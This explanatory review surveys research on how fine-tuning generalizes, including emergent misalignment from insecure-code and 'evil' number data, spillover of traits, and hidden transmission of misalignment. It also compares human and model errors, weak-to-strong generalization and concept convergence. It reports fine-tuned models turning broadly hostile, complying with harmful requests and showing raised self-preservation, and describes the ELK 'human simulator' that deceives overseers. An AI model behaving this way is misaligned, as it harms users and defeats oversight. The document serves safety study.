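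The effect also depended on the format of the prompt. When the researchers asked for answers in the form of Python code, misaligned answers became more frequent, even in models that had shown none before. They also trained GPT-4o to continue lists of numbers, using lists that GPT-4o had written when instructed to be evil. These lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model was most often misaligned when a question closely followed the format of its training data, so it had not simply learned to be hostile in general.

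The broader rule need not be harmful. In a December 2025 paper, Betley, Cocola and others named a related effect "weird generalization". *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper as showing that a little fine-tuning in a narrow context can carry over to new ones. For example, if every training answer calls a bird by its nineteenth-century name, the examples fit both "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone in the nineteenth century would". A question about recent inventions would distinguish the two rules.

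### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

A simple calculation shows how fine-tuning on code can affect a model's answers to other requests. Suppose the model's chance of giving a harmful answer depends on a score with two parts, one that applies to every request and one that applies only to requests for code. At first the general part is −6 and the code part is 0, so the model gives harmful answers about 0.25 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on harmful code then raises the total for coding requests to 2, which corresponds to an 88 percent chance of a harmful answer.

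Both parts affect every training example in the same way, so gradient descent raises each of them by 4. This raises the score for all other requests from −6 to −2, and about 12 percent of the answers to those requests become harmful, even though none of the training examples were of this kind. Raising only the code part, by 8, would have fitted the training data equally well, but gradient descent doesn't find that solution because nothing in the data distinguishes the two parts.

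Real models are far more complicated, but the calculation fits the finding that harmful answers are more common when questions resemble the training data, because those questions share more of the features that training changed. It also suggests that harmless examples in the same training set should counteract the effect. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which at least 75 percent of the examples had to be insecure code before broad misalignment appeared. The calculation doesn't explain why training on insecure code that users had requested didn't cause broad misalignment. An explanation would have to consider what the model learns from the code as well as how broadly it generalizes.

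Anna Soligo and colleagues state the general claim in the title of their 2026 paper, "Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard". In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues provide some support for it. They varied the training schedule for one narrow dataset, hoping to find a solution that left other behaviour unchanged, but found no strong run that fitted the training data at least as well and was also better aligned on other questions. Ordinary changes to the schedule didn't lead to such a solution, though one may still exist.

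Models do not always learn the broad rule. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction several times between successive copies. In terms of the calculation above, the result depends on which features the model already has when fine-tuning begins.

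*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced broad misalignment through narrow fine-tuning but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. Answer length largely explained why a handful of well-behaved examples appeared to undo the misalignment almost immediately. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. Examples that an experimenter thinks differ only in moral character may therefore teach the model something about length.

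### Forecasting side effects

If the examples don't determine what else a model learns, it would help to be able to predict it. In October 2026, Hunter and colleagues tested several ways of doing so. They chose 24 traits, such as cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking, and tried to strengthen each one in three language models. They used four methods: an instruction in the prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward. After each run, they measured the model on all 24 traits. They call the side effects *spillover*:

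spillover from A to B = score on B after training for A − score on B before

An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 100. The researchers rescaled the scores so that changes near either end count for more, since a rise from 90 to 98 closes most of the gap to 100, unlike a rise from 50 to 58. On average, side effects were about a quarter as large as the intended change.

The next table shows how well different forecasts matched the side effects of fine-tuning. A value of 1 would mean a forecast ranked all the effects correctly, and 0 would mean it was useless.

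| Forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning, done on the other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average side effects of training the model for other traits | 0.58 |
| Best predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning the same model on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The models' predictions about themselves | 0.24 |
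| The reverse effect, of training for B on A | 0.18 |

The best forecast requires running the same training on other models and observing the results. It may be accurate partly because every model was trained on the same examples. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that written answers meant to show one trait usually contain hints of others. For instance, an answer meant to be cooperative may also sound obedient, and all three models could learn obedience from it. Claude predicted the effects from descriptions of the traits and the test materials, which is closer to what a developer would want, but it did only about half as well.

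Much of the spillover had little to do with the trait in question. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning for almost anything led to more claims of sentience, fewer refusals of harmful requests and less concern for the user. These changes had a correlation of 0.88 with the differences between Qwen3.5-9B and its *base model*, the version before post-training. Fine-tuning seems to have partly undone that post-training.

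Some side effects would have been hard to predict. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on average, and fine-tuning them to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. The researchers did each fine-tuning run only once, so the size of any single effect is uncertain. Effects that appear in all three models are less likely to be due to chance.

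A model's internal activity might allow better forecasts. Zhang and colleagues found that they could use a model's activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward.

### Does the model take on a character?

The best-known explanation for these effects is that fine-tuning changes which character a model plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its initial training text, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, training examples are evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is.

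This accounts for the insecure code result. Suppose a helpful character would slip a security flaw into someone's program one time in a hundred, and a malicious one would do so half the time. By Bayes' rule, each such example multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious by 50. If the user has asked for a flaw, both characters will supply it, and the odds stay about the same. The explanation also predicts that the change will show up in answers about other subjects, because a character has opinions about those too.

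Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) split a model's internal activity into separate features and looked for those that pushed it towards misaligned answers. The strongest was a feature that, in the original training text, responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially activating it made the model give misaligned answers, so the feature can cause them. But "toxic persona" is the researchers' label, and a feature for hostile language in general might look much the same.

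*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety alignment. Qwen3.5-9B's drift towards its base model gives this some support. But erosion can't be the whole explanation, since Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, which had no safety training to lose. The models they trained on insecure code also usually continued to refuse openly harmful requests, though refusals should have been among the first behaviours to disappear if fine-tuning had only eroded the safety training. Models trained to comply with openly harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned.

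Other results don't fit the persona explanation well. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can become misaligned by training on lists of numbers from a misaligned model, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It is hard to see what the remaining numbers could reveal about anyone's character. Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait had rather different side effects, with a correlation of only 0.42, although both should have selected much the same character. If models simply took on human-like characters, the correlations between traits in people should also have predicted the side effects better than they did.

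Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona explanation is right about the direction of the changes but far from complete. That seems fair, since the explanation accounts for the contrast between requested and unrequested insecure code better than its rivals do, but gives developers little help in predicting what new examples will teach. Most of the evidence also comes from models that learned by imitating written answers. A LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* raises the question of whether models will remain as persona-like when reinforcement learning makes up a larger share of their training.

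## Whether human errors predict machine errors

A developer who can't predict what a model will learn from its training data might still hope to predict its errors from the errors people make. This involves four separate questions: whether people and models get the same items wrong, whether people can tell in advance which items a model will get wrong, whether an exam written for people also tests a model, and whether a model trained on people's labels learns their mistakes.

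### Failing on the same items

Two classifiers can each be right 80 percent of the time and never fail on the same item. *Error consistency* measures how far two classifiers are right and wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed it for comparing people with image networks. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that researchers already used to measure agreement between human raters:

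*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two classifiers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Suppose a person and a model each sort 100 pictures and each get 80 right.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 10 |

The observed agreement is 0.80. If the person's and the model's errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, so chance agreement is 0.68. *κ* is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. The model fails on half of the pictures that the person gets wrong, compared with 20 percent of all the pictures.

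A *κ* of 1 means two classifiers fail on exactly the same items, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when the two are equally accurate, *κ* is the share of outcomes one would have to copy from the other, while answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the same agreement.

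*κ* is harder to interpret when the model and the person differ in accuracy. Suppose the model gets 95 of the 100 pictures right, and the person also got the other five wrong. They agree on 85 pictures, chance agreement is 0.77, and *κ* is only 0.35. This is lower than before, even though every mistake the model makes is now also a human mistake. A low *κ* for a very accurate model is therefore weak evidence that its errors are unlike human ones.

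### Pictures

In 2020, Geirhos and two colleagues tested people and networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, like the cat with an elephant's skin. People agreed with one another fairly well, with an average *κ* of 0.331. The *κ* between people and ResNet-50 was 0.068. It was no higher, at 0.066, for CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. The two networks' errors were much more like each other's than like people's, with a *κ* of 0.711 between them.

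Those networks had learned only from ImageNet. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 newer and older models on six distortions that were unlikely to appear even in training sets gathered from the web, such as photographs rebuilt from tiles of other photographs. Nineteen people supplied 11,400 answers for comparison. The best model got 67.5 percent of the pictures right, against 55.2 percent for the best person. Yet the paper reports that *κ* between models and people ranged only from 0.15 to 0.45 in one place, and from 0 to 0.4 in another.

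Li and colleagues conclude that the best models succeed in different ways from people. One distortion scattered small patches of other pictures over the photograph and, at full strength, hid about 92 percent of the object. The best model still did much better than the best person on this distortion, and the researchers think such models use whatever background remains visible.

The *κ* values are harder to interpret. Only one person saw each picture, so the study can't measure how well people agree with one another. The researchers also compared each model with all the human answers together, pooling those for mildly and severely distorted pictures. Suppose a person and a model both get 90 percent of mildly distorted pictures right and 30 percent of severely distorted ones, with equal numbers of each. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, *κ* over all the pictures is 0.375.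 Some of the agreement may therefore arise only because severe distortions are hard for both people and models.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped distortions by how much they lowered people's accuracy and excluded pictures so degraded that people could only guess. Models trained on pictures together with text made the most human-like errors overall. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 made more human-like errors than vision transformers did on mildly distorted pictures, but less human-like errors on severely distorted ones. No model's errors matched people's nearly as closely as people's errors matched each other's.

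The researchers also counted how often the two classifiers gave the same wrong answer when both got a picture wrong. On mildly distorted pictures, several models came close to the human level. So although a model often fails on different pictures from a person, the two may well give the same wrong answer when they both fail.

The gap between people and models seems reliable, but the rankings of the models are much less so. Klein and colleagues reanalysed an influential comparison of 52 models with people and found that the gap remained, while many differences between models could be due to chance. With 400 pictures, the uncertainty in a single *κ* spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and models. Xu and colleagues used human answers from the same collection, with four people per condition, so some of the same caution applies to their ranking, although it compares whole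 families of models.

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites a *κ* of about 0.39 between people on distorted pictures. The next table converts these figures into the chance that a second classifier fails on an item that the first got wrong. If both classifiers are right 80 percent of the time, that chance is *κ* + (1 − *κ*) × 0.2.

| Pair | *κ* | Chance that the second also fails (%) |
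|---|---|---|
| Unrelated classifiers | 0 | 20 |
| Person and ResNet-50, conflicting shape and texture | 0.068 | 25 |
| Two people, conflicting shape and texture | 0.331 | 46 |
| Two people, distorted pictures | 0.39 | 51 |

The last column is only an aid to reading *κ*, because the real accuracies were not all 80 percent. Still, it shows that one person's mistakes only moderately predict another's, and that they hardly predicted ResNet-50's mistakes on these pictures.

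How a network is trained affects how closely it matches people. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained versions of the same network that differed only in how much training rewarded predicting the labels versus modelling the pictures themselves. A mixture of the two came closest to people on all six of their comparisons.

A study of charts found a similar result with older models. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 851 questions about graphs. Questions that people found hard were somewhat harder for the models too, but no model matched the human pattern nearly as well as one half of the human sample matched the other. The best of the eight, GPT-4V, is now several generations old.

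### Soup on the table

Language models look much more human in everyday reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenes to complete. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the choice is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove, but both people and models often get this wrong. Both also systematically give the wrong answer about what happens to a wagon if Ali pushes on it from inside.

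The scenes fell into 11 categories, each with two formats, giving 22 averages. Across these, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with how strongly the model Gemma 4 12B favoured the right answer. For example, questions about directions were harder for both people and the model when they concerned a nearby painting instead of a distant city.

This is good evidence that people and some language models find the same kinds of scene difficult. It is weaker evidence about particular mistakes, because a category average doesn't identify which scenes a model will miss, and the match on single scenes was only moderate. Gemma 4 12B was also the best match among the 46 models, and it got 61 percent of the scenes right, compared with 71 percent for people. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90 and 87 percent, and their answers were less like people's. If this pattern continues, human mistakes will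 be a poorer guide to the mistakes of more accurate models, which people have more reason to use.

Studdiford and Lupyan also altered the activity of individual units in the models. Units that responded to a scene's content, such as whether it mentioned a city or a painting, contributed more to the models' resemblance to people than units that responded to its abstract structure. The researchers infer that people, too, rely heavily on matching familiar patterns. That is plausible, but they couldn't do the same experiment on people.

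Language models' errors look more human than those of image networks, possibly because language models learn from text that reflects people's associations, such as between stoves and warm soup. Image networks learn from pictures and labels, which contain little information about how people see.

### Foreseeing a model's failures

A teacher can often predict mistakes that she would not make herself. People might likewise learn to predict a model's errors, even if they and the model get different items wrong.

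In 2024, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people make such predictions. They use the term *human generalisation function* for the way someone gets from one observed answer to a belief about other answers. For example, a person who sees a model invert a matrix may expect it to be good at simple arithmetic. According to MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024), a news account of the work, participants saw a question that a person or a language model had got right or wrong, then judged whether the same person or model would answer a related question correctly. The researchers collected nearly 19,000 such judgments across 79 tasks. Participants were quite good at predicting how people would perform but much worse at predicting how language models would.

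When mistakes did a lot of harm, simpler models could be a better choice than GPT-4, because people overestimated what GPT-4 could do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 20. People trust a weak model with only 100 questions, and it gets 98 right, for a total of 58 points. They overestimate a stronger model and trust it with 1,000 questions, and it gets 950 right, for a total of −50. The stronger model may be better on every question and still do more harm, because people use it for questions they shouldn't trust it with.

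In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested a simpler way to predict errors. They asked people to rate the difficulty of various questions, including additions, anagrams and science questions, and compared the ratings with the answers of three families of language models. Models failed more often on questions that people considered harder, but there was no level of difficulty at which people could safely assume the models would be right. Larger models improved mostly on hard questions and still made some mistakes on easy ones. They also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers instead. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones.

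Both studies tested models no newer than GPT-4, so their error rates are out of date. Rambachan suggested that people might get better at predicting language models with experience. Other experiments help explain why people find this hard. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that people apply human notions of difficulty to language models even where these don't fit. Someone who sees a model fail at an easy sum may conclude that it can't do algebra. That would be a reasonable conclusion about a person, because people learn sums first.

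People also apply their judgments of one system to others, which *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes as a robust finding of earlier research. This can be reasonable when the systems fail in similar ways, as ResNet-50 and CORnet-S did, but it will mislead anyone who moves between models with different weaknesses.

A single rating of difficulty may be too crude. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and another group of colleagues used a language model to rate questions on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning and specialist knowledge each question required. A statistical program then used these ratings and a tested model's record on other questions to predict its success, and it did so well even on unfamiliar tasks. Since both steps were automated, the study doesn't show that people could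 do this unaided.

### Exams written for people

Exams depend on a similar prediction, since an examiner sees a few answers and draws a conclusion about all the others. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this works for people because of a fact about people that may not hold for models. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Someone who understands a concept has the correct interpretation of it, which means that they can tell every valid use from every invalid one.
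2. No exam can check every use.
3. People misunderstand concepts in only a few, structured ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.
4. A small set of questions can therefore be enough to rule out every misunderstanding that people have. The paper calls such a set a *keystone*.
5. A language model may misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does, and still answer the keystone questions correctly.
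6. So passing the exam shows that a model understands the concept only if its possible misunderstandings are the human ones.

A model that passes a test of a concept while misunderstanding it has *Potemkin understanding*, named after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

Bruner's cards show how much depends on the third premise. Suppose a test-taker has to show that she has learned "three green figures". If she considers only conjunctive rules, four cards are enough:

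| Card | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Three green squares, one border | yes |
| Three green circles, two borders | yes |
| One green square, one border | no |
| Three red squares, one border | no |

No other conjunctive rule fits these four answers. But if the test-taker might have learned any subset of the deck, 2^77 subsets fit the same answers, so she could pass the test and still be wrong about any of the other 77 cards.

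The argument is sound, but it doesn't mean that short exams can never work for models. A short exam works if any misunderstanding the model might have would lead it to answer at least one question wrong, whether or not people share that misunderstanding. An examiner who knew how models tend to go wrong could write different questions to catch those errors. Models are also unlikely to learn arbitrary subsets, because networks have strong biases of their own.

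To measure how often models pass tests without understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. They then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly, by classifying examples, writing new ones under certain constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

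| Model | Wrong when classifying (%) | Wrong when writing (%) | Wrong when editing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

The paper gives the overall figure for classifying as 0.55. The researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing, which would get half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, would score 1. The models therefore got about 27.5 percent of the questions wrong, not 55 percent.

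A more serious objection is that the researchers assumed how people would perform. They treat it as true by definition that a person who passes the keystone can use the concept, and they count a correct definition as such a keystone. But people also fail to apply rules they can state. In earlier work that Studdiford and Lupyan describe, people who could correctly explain the difference between odd and even numbers often misjudged 798 as odd. Hislop's volunteers did badly when they had to sort from written rules. If people who correctly defined a sunk cost also misclassified a quarter of the examples, the models' results would look ordinary. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same questions.

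The formal definition is also very strict, because it counts a single wrong answer as a misunderstanding. By that standard, anyone who has ever mistakenly called 798 odd doesn't understand even numbers. A wrong answer may come from carelessness, poor vision (as with many of the ConceptARC grids) or a doubtful label. The labels for the psychology questions relied on experts' opinions of posts from a Reddit forum about overreacting, and labellers tend to disagree about such material. Mancoridis and colleagues find that models often contradict themselves, but this could reflect unreliable performance as much as a strange concept.

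The seven models are old by now, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the argument doesn't depend on those rates. The low error consistency between people and image networks is some reason to take the argument's fifth premise seriously, although a list of right and wrong answers can't show what misunderstanding produced them.

### Human mistakes in the labels

When people label training data, a model may learn their mistakes as well as their knowledge. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, explains why this could be a problem even if the model has better information than the people do.

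In the report's thought experiment, a vault protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault and predicts what its cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal predictions could then reflect the theft, while a person watching the video would think the diamond was safe. The owners therefore train a *reporter*, an additional part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on scenes that people have labelled.

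Two kinds of reporter could do well on these examples. A *direct translator* puts into words what the system has worked out about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the camera fools people, so the examples that would tell them apart are the ones people can't label reliably.

Both reporters fit the labels perfectly if every label is correct, but the human simulator fits better if the labels contain human mistakes. Suppose people mislabel 1 percent of 10,000 scenes, always because of the same camera trick. The reporters can be compared by the length of the shortest message that conveys all the labels, which consists of a description of the reporter and corrections for its errors. The direct translator needs about 0.08 bits per label for corrections, or roughly 800 bits in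 total, while the human simulator needs none. The human simulator therefore gives the shorter message unless its description is at least 800 bits longer than the direct translator's. With a million scenes, that margin grows to about 80,000 bits, so collecting more data of the same kind favours the human simulator.

This happens only if the mistakes are predictable. If people mislabelled scenes at random, a simulator could not improve its predictions by modelling their errors.

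The vault thought experiment assumes that the system has knowledge a reporter could put into words. Alex Mallen and colleagues tested a version of that assumption in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity recovered 89 percent of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful prompts. So these models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. But the researchers had also trained them to answer correctly when "Bob" was absent, and that training favored keeping the right answer available. A model trained only on mistaken labels might not keep it available.

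### When the student knows more than the teacher

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what a strong model learns from a poor teacher in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small model as the teacher. They first trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. They scored the result as

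share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the large model's accuracy with correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered three-quarters of the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover none.

Students usually did better than their teachers. When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, using a method that gave weight to GPT-4's own confident answers, it recovered nearly 80 percent of the gap on language tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about 10 percent of the gap in predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

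Larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, although training rewarded them for agreeing. But students copied more of the mistakes as training continued. In some cases, a student's accuracy rose at first and then fell as the student began to fit the mistakes.

A student is more likely to copy a teacher's mistakes when it can express them easily. Suppose the correct rule is "three green figures" and two equally accurate teachers each label the whole deck with six errors. If the first teacher's errors are scattered at random, "three green figures" will almost always still fit the labels better than any other conjunctive rule, and a student that considers only such rules will correct all six. The second teacher mistakenly believes that the figures must also be squares, so the six errors are the cards with three green circles or three green crosses, one of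 each per border condition. "Three green squares" then fits every label, and the same student will copy all six errors.

Moses Charikar and colleagues proved a more general result in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). It applies to predicting numbers, with mean squared difference as the measure of error, when the student can express the correct rule and any average of two rules it can express:

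student's error ≤ teacher's error − difference between student and teacher

Under these conditions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount their answers differ. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student's answers differ from the teacher's by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that student language models gained more from training when they were less similar to their teacher models, as measured by a variant of error consistency. Low agreement between human and model errors makes human errors a poor guide to a model's errors, but it may also help the model correct its errors when it learns from people.

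Burns and colleagues warned that models might find it harder to surpass human teachers than small-model teachers. Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, so human mistakes may be especially easy for them to imitate. Studdiford and Lupyan give some reason for concern. When they showed a second group of people scenes that the first group had got wrong, the second group tended to make the same mistakes, so many of these errors were systematic. If those people had labelled the wagon scene for a training set, most of the labels would probably have been wrong in the direction the models already tended towards.

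## Whether capable learners arrive at the same concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. If every capable learner ended up with roughly the concepts people have, the same exams would work for machines, and a few examples would usually be enough to show a machine what someone meant. Writers on AI have argued both for and against the idea that capable learners end up with similar concepts, and some of their premises can now be tested.

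### Molecular smiles

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more capable machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would surely not confuse those with human smiles. Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* (2008) that a program can easily tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels, but nothing in the pictures determines whether both count as smiles.

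Suppose the training examples are three smiles labelled "yes", and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled "no". Later the machine comes across galaxies, tiny factories and molecular smiley faces. A rule that accepts the molecular faces fits the training labels as well as a rule that rejects them. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. The labelled examples fit the intended concept, and also other concepts that differ from it on cases the examples leave out.
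2. Which of these the machine learns depends on its inductive bias.
3. People's judgements about new cases depend on many human values, which the machine's bias need not reflect.
4. A machine that can make new kinds of things will reach cases on which the concepts differ.
5. So it may well make things that meet its own criterion and that people don't want.

Yudkowsky supports the first premise by counting the ways to sort all possible pictures of a given size. As with the subsets of Bruner's deck, the number is enormous but proves little by itself, because any learner that generalises ignores nearly all of these ways of sorting. The argument depends much more on the third and fourth premises.

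The fourth matters because a gap in the examples does no harm until a case falls in it. Suppose people would reject one in a million of the things a machine's criterion accepts. If a classifier accepts a thousand of these at random, there is a 0.1 percent chance that people would reject any of them. A machine that searches ten million of them for the highest score will almost certainly find some that people would reject, and it will choose one of those if it scores higher than everything people would accept.

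A change in circumstances can also produce cases where the concepts disagree, as it did when researchers moved the coin in CoinRun. Yudkowsky tells a story, which he warns may not be true, about a network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It sorted 100 held-back photographs perfectly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. In the original photographs, the tanks appeared only on cloudy days, so the network had learned to detect cloudy weather instead of tanks.

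The essay adds that even a perfect concept of a smile wouldn't save Hibbard's plan, because the goal itself would be wrong. A powerful machine could achieve it by fixing people's faces into permanent smiles. The essay also notes that for some new cases, people have no settled answer for a machine to learn. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece can't show whether switching off life support is murder, because nobody who labelled them would have had to think about it.

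### Information that travels

John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) challenges the third premise. It is based on the observation that most details of a thing make no difference far away. A gear contains a vast number of jostling atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. In a sealed box of bouncing balls, tiny errors in the balls' starting positions grow with every collision until those positions are useless for prediction, but the number of balls and their total energy stay the same.

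Let *X* be the full state of one part of the world and *Y* the state of a distant part. An abstraction of *X* is a summary *f*(*X*), much shorter than *X*, for which

*P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*Y* | *f*(*X*))

Someone who knows the summary can therefore predict *Y* as well as someone who knows every detail of *X*. The argument for convergence is then:

1. In most physical systems, a short summary carries all the information that matters at a distance.
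2. Many kinds of learner need to predict or affect distant things, so they will find roughly the same summaries.
3. The concepts people ordinarily use are mostly summaries of this kind.
4. So capable learners will have roughly the concepts that people have.

This would give a reason to prefer "green" to "grue" that doesn't depend on anyone's language, since the date an emerald is first examined doesn't affect the light it reflects. It also gives some reason to expect a capable learner to separate human smiles from molecular ones, because only the human ones help predict what a person will do next. That difference wouldn't help a network trained only to match labels on photographs, but it would help one that also had to predict people's behavior.

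In the discussion below *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the post that introduced his project, Wentworth adds that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, meaning that none is arbitrarily close to another. Pointing near one would then be enough to identify it. He notes that people can work out what someone means by a word from a modest number of examples, which would be impossible if the word could mean any set of things. This is a good argument that people share a restricted hypothesis space, but a weaker argument that machines share it too, because people's similar brains, bodies and upbringings could also explain why they share it.

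Other participants doubted that the summaries are unique. One pointed out that traditional Polynesian navigators steer by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge. Traditional and modern sailors can both navigate the same ocean, but their concepts differ so much that each group has trouble following the other's. Another participant thought the hypothesis was more plausible for "tree" than for "justice", because the concept of justice probably depends on human instincts and history as well as on the things it describes.

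That is a serious problem for using the hypothesis against Yudkowsky, whose argument is mainly about concepts that depend on human values. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky rejects natural abstractions and expects AI systems to have alien concepts, at least where it matters. The two could therefore agree about trees and gears but disagree about what concept of "good" a machine would learn. Wentworth has also conceded that one of his reasons for expecting the summaries to be short was too strong.

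### Comparing neighbours

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. A network's *representation* of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers produces in response. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things, because on this view pictures and text are both shadows of the same world.

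One can't compare two networks' lists number by number, because each network arranges its numbers in its own way. Huh and colleagues compared *nearest neighbours* instead, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the *k* others that a vision network represented most similarly. For its caption, they found the *k* others that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the share of neighbours that match:

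score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / *k*)

With 1,024 pictures and *k* = 10, chance would produce a score of about 0.01. Better language models matched vision networks more closely, but the score reached only 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

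They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and a bias towards simple functions narrows the choice further. They also prove that certain learners, which predict what occurs together, would converge exactly in an idealised world where pictures and text each capture every event completely. They acknowledge that the real world isn't like this. No caption conveys everything about watching a solar eclipse, and it is hard to show a belief in freedom of speech in a picture.

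Convergence can also come from the training method. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) shows that, in one class of simple linear networks, gradient descent leads any two networks to perfectly aligned representations, although other solutions exist. If something similar happens in larger networks, their agreement may reflect gradient descent as much as reality.

### How much of the agreement survives

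Three studies from 2026 tested the evidence more strictly. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks' representations are unrelated. Larger networks can represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which produces more accidental similarity, and networks with more layers give researchers more pairs of layers to search for the best match. To correct for this, the team shuffled which caption went with which picture, repeated the whole analysis, and counted only similarity above nearly all the shuffled results.

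Linear CKA measures how similarly two networks arrange all the items. After the correction, its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. As the language model's ability increased, the two networks had more nearest neighbours in common, but their distances between items did not become more similar.

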